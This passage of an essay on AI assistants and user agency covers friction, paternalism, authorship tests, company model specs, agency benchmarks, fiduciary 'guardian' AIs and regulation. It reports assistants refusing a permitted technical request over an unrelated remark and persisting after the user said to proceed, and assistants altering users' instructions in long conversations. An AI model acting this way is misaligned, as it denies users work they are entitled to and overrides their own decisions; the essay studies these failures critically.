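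Whether that is good or bad depends on who stopped. Of the 61 people whom the assistant asked, 37 chose to hear its view, and 68% of them ended up favouring suspension. Among the 24 who went straight ahead, 42% did, almost the same share as in the group that got the letter at once. The assistant's arguments may have persuaded the listeners, or people who already had doubts may have been more willing to listen. Asking also didn't stop everyone who had doubts. Of all 61 people, 37 sent a letter, and the totals imply that at least 11 of these senders said afterwards that they favoured suspension.

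Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for decisions with high enough stakes, which include the resignation but not the restaurant. The way the assistant asks probably matters too. Participants had to repeat themselves before they saw a letter. Someone who sees the finished letter next to the question might be less likely to give up, though Yang didn't test this.

They were also asked only once, whereas the software practitioners who clicked through familiar permission requests had seen them many times. If an assistant asks about everything, users will probably approve its requests out of habit, which is another reason for it to ask rarely.

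### Other ways to keep the user involved

An assistant can ask for the user's own answer before giving its own. Yang cites research by Buçinca and colleagues which found that making people stop and examine an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. In Röttger's study, AI changed readers' impressions of a writer about half as much when it started from the writer's own paragraph. But the user then has to write that paragraph, which may be what she wanted to avoid. People also tend to like this kind of help less, as Cheng's participants did, so a company that follows its users' ratings will be tempted to remove the step. Asking first makes most sense when the text is meant to express the user's own view, as in a reference for a colleague or a wedding speech, and very little sense in an appeal against a parking fine.

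Offering alternatives takes less effort, but it may not help much. Draxler's participants felt little ownership even of a postcard text they had picked from three written by AI. Alternatives are more useful if they differ in something the user cares about. The project manager has a real choice if the assistant offers three care homes at different distances from her father's friends, but not if it offers three polite wordings of the same decision. She should also be able to ask what the assistant left out when it selected the three options.

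An undo button lets an assistant act without interrupting the user. It suits the restaurant booking well, but it works only if the user notices a mistake while she can still correct it. Parsons could reverse her setting, but not in the seconds she had. For messages, an assistant can get some of the same benefit by waiting ten minutes before it sends them, but this doesn't help if the user can't check her phone in that time, for example because she is giving a presentation.

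An activity log can show people what they have stopped noticing. Most of Cheng's participants didn't know which role they used AI for most often until they saw the results, though the study did not test whether they then changed their habits. For the project manager, a weekly summary of what the assistant bought, sent and decided, including the printer ink, would probably be more useful than a complete record with 400 entries.

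Planned periods without help are for abilities she wants to keep. She might write Monday's client letters herself and use the assistant for the rest of the week. This would take perhaps an extra hour or two, and her letters may be worse at first. Partial help may be enough when the aim is to learn, since the Turkish students who got hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. Nobody should schedule breaks from help that controls an illness, as the veteran's stimulator did.

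### When friction becomes paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a competent adult's choices for her own good. Some assistants already do it. In one of the public reports that Yang collected, an assistant refused a technical request and brought up the user's unrelated remark about sleeping badly. It kept treating the remark as relevant after the user told it to proceed. Other assistants demanded that users commit to taking action, or stopped work and told them to type the data into a spreadsheet themselves. None of these users had asked to be supervised, unlike the programmer who was delighted when an assistant refused to write his code.

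Consent makes a large difference, and so does how easily the user can get past an obstacle. Asking the project manager one question about a resignation barely interferes with her, because she can dismiss it in a second. Making her wait until morning would be paternalistic, even if waiting was good advice, unless she had set that rule herself on a calmer day. Limits that protect other people need a different justification. If a device did not let Parsons lower her stimulation while she was driving, it would protect other drivers and her grandsons as well as her.

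Nagarajan's gate takes its goals from the user or a clinician. An assistant has no clinician, and a company could easily substitute its own idea of what is good for the user. The company might decide that she values reflection and then have the assistant question everything she does. The goals should come from her, in settings she can read and change. A harder case is a user who seems manic and wants to give away her savings. The Dutch patient's doctors could examine him and adjust his stimulation before they asked what he wanted. An assistant can do neither, so it would do better to slow down that one transaction and suggest she call someone she trusts than to take over her decisions generally.

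Friction is also much harder on some people than on others. An extra confirmation takes the project manager a moment, but Bradford Smith has to use his implant to move a cursor to it, and a person with tremor may need a caregiver's help to press a button. If an assistant made Smith write a full answer before offering a draft, it would withhold the help he uses it for. Otto would gain nothing from a planned week without his notebook. Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately prefer speed to fine control.

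But the same people can find mistakes harder to correct, as the woman in pain did. They need fewer checks, placed where a mistake would matter most. A speech BCI could skip confirmation for most words and ask the user to confirm the whole sentence when one doubtful word would reverse its meaning. The user could answer with whatever movement they control best, perhaps a glance. Designers shouldn't guess these preferences from a diagnosis. Merner's patients all had Parkinson's disease, but they disagreed about how much control they wanted and changed their minds within six months.

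### Testing for authorship

Researchers need to measure authorship to compare these designs, and Bhat's writers showed that asking people whether they feel in control isn't enough. Nagarajan suggests adding measures such as how often users override the system and how long corrections take. These are useful, but a low override rate is as ambiguous as a long run of approvals.

Changing the amount of help gives clearer evidence. Suppose the project manager notes in one sentence what she wants each client letter to say. The assistant then gives her one of three levels of help, chosen at random, and someone who doesn't know which level she had compares the letter with her note. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

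| Help | Minutes per letter | Letters that match her note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 97% |
| Comments on her own draft | 20 | 96% |
| A full draft for her to approve | 10 | 84% |

Comments save ten minutes with almost no downside. The full draft saves another ten, but about one letter in six doesn't say what she meant. She might accept that for routine letters but not for complaints. A draft can also give her a better idea, so a mismatch isn't always a fault. Researchers should therefore show her the difference a day later and ask which version she stands by.

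Researchers could also test the user without the assistant. A week after she chose a care home with its help, they could ask her to explain what she decided, why, and which homes she turned down. If she can name only the home she chose, she probably approved the choice more than she made it. People forget the reasons for their own decisions too, so researchers would have to compare her answers with those about similar decisions she made alone. They should also score her reasons separately from how fast she works unaided, because someone who now takes an hour to write a letter alone has lost some ability, but the letter may still be entirely her own.

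This test would be unfair to Smith, who can't speak and shouldn't have to give up his tools to prove that his opinions are his own. Researchers could instead let him keep his tools and show him two finished replies that differ in one claim, only one of which he approved the week before. If he can reliably pick the one he meant and say what is wrong with the other, the reply is still his own, even though he had help writing it.

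## What should providers and regulators require of assistants?

A company can sell an assistant without running any of these tests. The project manager could buy her wristband, accept the terms and wear it to work the same day. Rita Leggett, by contrast, got her implant through a clinical trial.

| | Implant trial | Wristband assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | An ethics committee reviews the plan | Usually no outside review |
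| Consent | A conversation and a signed form | Terms accepted on a screen |
| Follow-up | Scheduled visits, with harms recorded | Ratings, complaints and usage data |
| If something goes wrong | A clinician examines the patient | Customer support |
| Changes | The committee approves important ones | The company updates the software |

Much of the difference in oversight between brain implants and assistants is reasonable, because brain surgery can kill and a wristband is easy to take off. Requiring a year of committee review before every new app would mostly delay useful products. But people whom an assistant changes gradually may need follow-up too, even though they haven't had surgery.

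### Where clinical oversight falls short

Committees don't guarantee that anyone studies these changes. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, most of them in people with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tremor. Only one study had a section on ethics. Most reported that patients had consented, but just five looked at how patients reached the decision. In one of those five, discussions went on for ten months before surgery.

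None of the 66 evaluated what the device did to a patient's identity. Fifteen measured quality of life after treatment but only nine measured it before, so at least six had no baseline. Patients also told the researchers things that symptom scores would have missed. For example, one man with tremor chose not to switch his system on because he worried about repeated operations to replace the battery.

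The studies dealt with medical harms more thoroughly, and 56 of them discussed side effects. In one long-term study of an epilepsy stimulator, 9.8% of participants had suicidal thoughts, behaviour or attempts, and most of these people had a history of depression. But an earlier trial of such a device had compared real with sham stimulation and found no significant difference. Companies can count crises in their users' conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude, but without a comparison group they can't tell whether the assistant contributed.

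Some teams may have talked to patients about identity and left it out of their articles, so the review covers only what researchers report, which may be less than what they do. Haag and colleagues recommend standard templates for reporting consent, privacy and patients' experience, along with nine broader steps that range from training to environmental assessments. The templates seem the most useful for assistants. Requiring only an ethics committee could produce a signed approval and little else. A rule could instead specify what the company has to measure, such as what users can do unaided and whether their families have noticed a change.

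### What companies want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

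*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the spec's most relevant passage, which concerns users who may later regret what they ask for. A model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, an assistant could ask the project manager one question about the resignation but could not rewrite the letter. Under new guidance on context, models also should not let a user's history override the details of a request, which is the failure Yang found in long conversations.

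Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The resignation example is fairly easy. It is harder to say what a model should do when a user has, for a year, asked it to settle every quarrel with her sister and been glad of the help each time.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but Claude should respond differently if she has said she wants to improve. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping her find other sources. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign.

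This is close to Frankfurt's test of endorsement and has the same weakness. A year of conversations may have shaped how the user reflects on a habit as well as the habit itself. In practice, the model also has to predict what the user would endorse, usually from one conversation, and nobody asks her later.

These documents matter because companies use them in training. Anthropic's process works roughly like this:

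1. Claude models use the constitution to write training material, including conversations in which it is relevant and answers that fit it.
2. They also rank possible answers by how well they fit.
3. Training on this material makes answers like the preferred ones more likely in the next model.

The constitution therefore works mainly by shaping the model during training, not as a rulebook that the model looks up before each reply. Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training but says that Claude's outputs may not always match it. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI also admits its current models don't fully follow the new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods. Other training signals, such as user ratings, may work against these documents, since users tend to rate disempowering conversations highly.

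Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law. That would give outsiders a standard that Anthropic didn't write, but it wouldn't settle many cases soon, because Bublitz and colleagues say the contours of the most relevant right, the right to mental integrity, "still need to be drawn".

A bigger limitation is that the companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. OpenAI needed no outside approval for the October update, which moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz was sad to see this change but reports that it may make little difference in practice.

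### Do models support their users' agency?

Outsiders can at least test the results. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, which scores models on six kinds of behaviour:

- **Asking clarifying questions** when a request lacks something important.
- **Avoiding value manipulation**, which means not trying to talk users out of values they have stated.
- **Correcting misinformation** that could affect a user's choice.
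- **Deferring important decisions** to the user.
- **Encouraging learning** when a user wants to learn.
- **Maintaining social boundaries** with users who treat the assistant as a friend or partner.

Language models write the simulated users' messages, and another scores each assistant's reply against a rubric. The researchers found that assistants generally gave low to moderate support for user agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models weren't consistently more supportive, so companies can't expect the problem to disappear as their models improve.

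Anthropic's mixed result shows why a single total is a poor guide for buyers. The result also depends on a debatable standard. If a user says that loyalty to his boss matters more than his health, a friend might well argue with him, and arguing openly isn't manipulation. The test examines individual replies, so it would miss an assistant that starts altering instructions after ten rounds of conversation, as some did in Yang's experiment. The model marking the replies may miss the same problems as the models it marks. A supportive reply also doesn't show that the person was better able to decide afterwards. The tested models are now old as well.

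HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, tests models on the same 800 scenarios under ordinary conditions, with instructions to protect users' wellbeing, and with instructions to disregard it. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when instructed to disregard users' wellbeing. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can write such instructions, so regulators would need to test the finished wristband as well as the model it uses.

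### An assistant that owes its user loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees have legal duties to the people they serve, because those people depend on them and can't easily check their work. The law calls someone with such duties a fiduciary. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed extending the idea to companies that hold people's data. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to build it into AI systems that interpret brain signals, with three duties:

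- **Loyalty:** the system doesn't put profit or other people's interests above the user's, and it discloses conflicts of interest.
- **Care:** its makers test and monitor it properly, and it supports the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- **Confidentiality:** it exposes as little of the user's brain data as possible and shares it only with informed consent.

They would enforce the duties partly with a second AI, the guardian, which checks each action the main system proposes and can block it. In their example, a paralysed person uses a robotic arm, and the main system detects brain activity that precedes her awareness of wanting to reach for something. The guardian would let the main system use this activity to respond faster once she forms the intention, but not to start the movement for her. The main system would also compare its predictions with what she then consciously does,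 and recalibrate if the two diverge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the guardian to Anthropic's constitutional approach. The comparison is a little misleading, because Anthropic's constitution mainly shapes a model during training, whereas a guardian would check actions as they happen. A guardian could catch behaviour that training had missed, but the same company would probably build both the model and the guardian, and could weaken the guardian if loyalty to users became expensive. The proposal therefore adds outside audits, legal penalties and separate bodies to hold the data.

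The proposal concerns brain interfaces, but a shopping assistant is a simpler example of how an auditor could check loyalty. The auditor could give it the same order for printer ink a thousand times, with the same prices and delivery dates, and change only which shop pays the provider a commission. If the commission changes where the assistant buys the ink, the assistant isn't loyal. Confidentiality is almost as simple to check. The auditor could tell the assistant about a colleague's drinking, then have a client ask about that colleague's late report, and check whether the reply mentions the drinking.

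Loyalty is much harder to define when the user's own interests conflict. The project manager wants to save time but also to stay able to write a difficult letter herself. A subscription company earns more if she keeps needing it, but it would be hard to prove that any particular helpful draft was disloyal. OpenAI's interests can also conflict with its users'. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is an ordinary aim for a business, but a lawyer couldn't put it ahead of a client's interests.

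An assistant could also be loyal and still decide too much for its user. Suppose it knows the project manager's father well, has no commercial interest in any care home, and picks the best one without asking her. Nobody has exploited her, but she didn't make the decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that a system warn the user or offer a less risky option instead of refusing. It should pause to explain if she seems confused or under pressure, and proceed if she understands and still wants to go ahead.

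For most purposes, an assistant should be loyal in the way a lawyer is rather than the way a trustee is. A trustee manages property on someone's behalf and often decides how to invest it, while a lawyer advises and the client decides whether to accept a settlement. The assistant's duty of care therefore has to include the user's part in the decision. An auditor would have to check this separately, for instance by asking the user later to explain the choice.

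### Testing before sale

Courts can make a company pay after its product has harmed someone, but too late for the people already affected. Bublitz and colleagues want consumer brain implants to pass a Mental Impact Assessment before they go on sale. Researchers would look for effects on thought, feeling and behaviour under realistic conditions, using detailed interviews as well as standard tests, and keep watching for problems that appear only after long use by many people. The proposal would bar companies from selling non-medical implants until such an assessment exists and works, and would ban these implants for children.

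Bublitz and colleagues concede that some past moratoria failed or held back useful research. They still think a ban on selling non-medical implants is justified, because they see no pressing need for these devices and medical research could continue. The same argument doesn't work for assistants, because more than a billion people already use AI, some for help they badly need, and most can stop without an operation.

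The assessment itself is easier to transfer, and Bublitz and colleagues suggest that it might extend to other digital technologies. The EU requires makers of non-medical devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull to reduce psychological risks as far as possible. The maker of a wristband that listens all day and advises its wearer has no comparable duty, though the wristband might affect the wearer more than a weak current through the scalp would.

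A company can replace an assistant's model before a six-month study is finished, as OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1. One answer is to assess lasting features, such as continuous listening or unprompted advice, before sale, and to study updates as they are released. A company could give an update to a random half of willing users first and to the rest three months later. If the first group became worse at managing without the assistant, or their families reported a change, the company would know before everyone had the update.

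Cost is another problem. If companies had to pay for every assessment, small ones might drop out and leave the market to Amazon and Meta. Bublitz and colleagues suggest public funding, with results that anyone can read. Regulators could also require the full assessment only for tightly coupled products, since a chatbot that answers questions about train times doesn't need one.

### Rules already adopted

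Governments have adopted several rules against manipulation and other risks to the mind. The table shows how far each applies to someone who slowly comes to depend on an assistant that serves her well.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach gradual dependence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO Recommendation on neurotechnology, adopted November 2025 | Asks states to protect mental integrity and freedom of thought; not binding | Not for ordinary assistants |
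| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, since February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Rarely |
| New York companion law, since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion is not human; a plan for users at risk of suicide | No |
| California companion law, since January 2026 | Disclosure where users could be misled; a suicide protocol; extra protection for minors | Barely |

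*Consent in flux* describes the UNESCO document as the world's first recommendation of its kind. The document advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology in children and calls for stronger rules on products that could foster addiction. But it covers technology that measures or affects the nervous system, so a wristband with microphones falls outside its main focus. According to Bublitz and colleagues, the negotiators also left the use of neurotechnology for enhancement unresolved.

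The EU ban applies directly to AI, and breaking it can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. But it covers a system only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that secretly steered a user into ruinous loans could meet all these conditions. If the project manager stops planning her own week because the assistant plans it well, nobody has used a forbidden technique. A related ban covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, but it too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

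The two American laws cover companion chatbots. New York requires them to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for users the company knows to be minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. Such reminders may help someone who has started to think of a chatbot as human, but the GPT-4o users who grieved mostly knew what they were talking to. Both laws also exempt some business and productivity tools, so an assistant that writes letters to clients may not be covered. An earlier version of the California bill addressed dependence more directly by banning the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

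China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. They would have required providers of humanlike AI to assess how dependent users were and to step in when someone showed signs of addiction. Such rules address dependence, but they also require a company to monitor its users' emotions closely, which gives it more of the knowledge it would need to manipulate them.

Regulators could require providers to test whether an assistant weakens abilities its users want to keep, publish the results, and offer a setting that leaves more of the work to users. It would also help if users could stop using the assistant, or lose access to it, without losing everything they had come to rely on. Regulators would be wrong to ban dependence itself, because some people are better off depending on a tool, as Otto is with his notebook and Bradford Smith with his implant.

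### Duties when an assistant is withdrawn

OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. European consumer law already requires a company to give reasonable notice of a change that significantly harms a consumer's use of a digital service, and generally lets the consumer cancel without charge within 30 days. But a user who is upset about losing the assistant needs something other than the right to cancel.

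Advance notice that an assistant will lose functions gives people time to practise a skill or find a replacement. No study shows how much time they need, but three months would be a reasonable minimum for an assistant that people use every day. The provider should also say which functions will disappear, because a person who uses the assistant to remember her medicine has more to arrange than one who uses it for recipes.

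Continued access matters most to people whose old problems would return without it. During the notice period, they should be able to keep the old version at a fair price while they try the new one. Anthropic has promised to preserve its released models for as long as the company exists, which makes later access possible but doesn't guarantee it. Dangerous versions must be an exception. OpenAI was right to withdraw its overly flattering update quickly in April 2025, and in such cases it would be enough for the provider to explain why and offer the closest safe substitute.

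A duty to continue the service won't protect users if the company has no money. NeuroVista's investors had already left when Leggett offered to buy her implant. Regulators could require providers of assistants for people with serious disabilities to set aside enough money to run the service for a few months if the company fails. Implant makers would need to fund years of maintenance, as well as the repeated consent that Zhao and Lin propose.

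Memory is the easiest thing to hand over and perhaps the most useful. European data protection law gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided, in a form another service can read. Regulators interpret this to include data a device observes but not the conclusions a company draws from it. The project manager could probably get her transcripts, but not Bee's conclusion, reached over several weeks, that she gives up exercise by Friday. A good export would include such conclusions, her standing instructions and her corrections, in words she can read and edit before another assistant uses them.

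But her memory file also contains information about other people, including what her husband said at breakfast, her side of the quarrel with her sister, and her worry about Omar, who never agreed to any of it. She should be able to move her appointments and preferences to a new provider with one tap. The export should leave out remarks about other people, including her worry about Omar, unless she chooses to include them.
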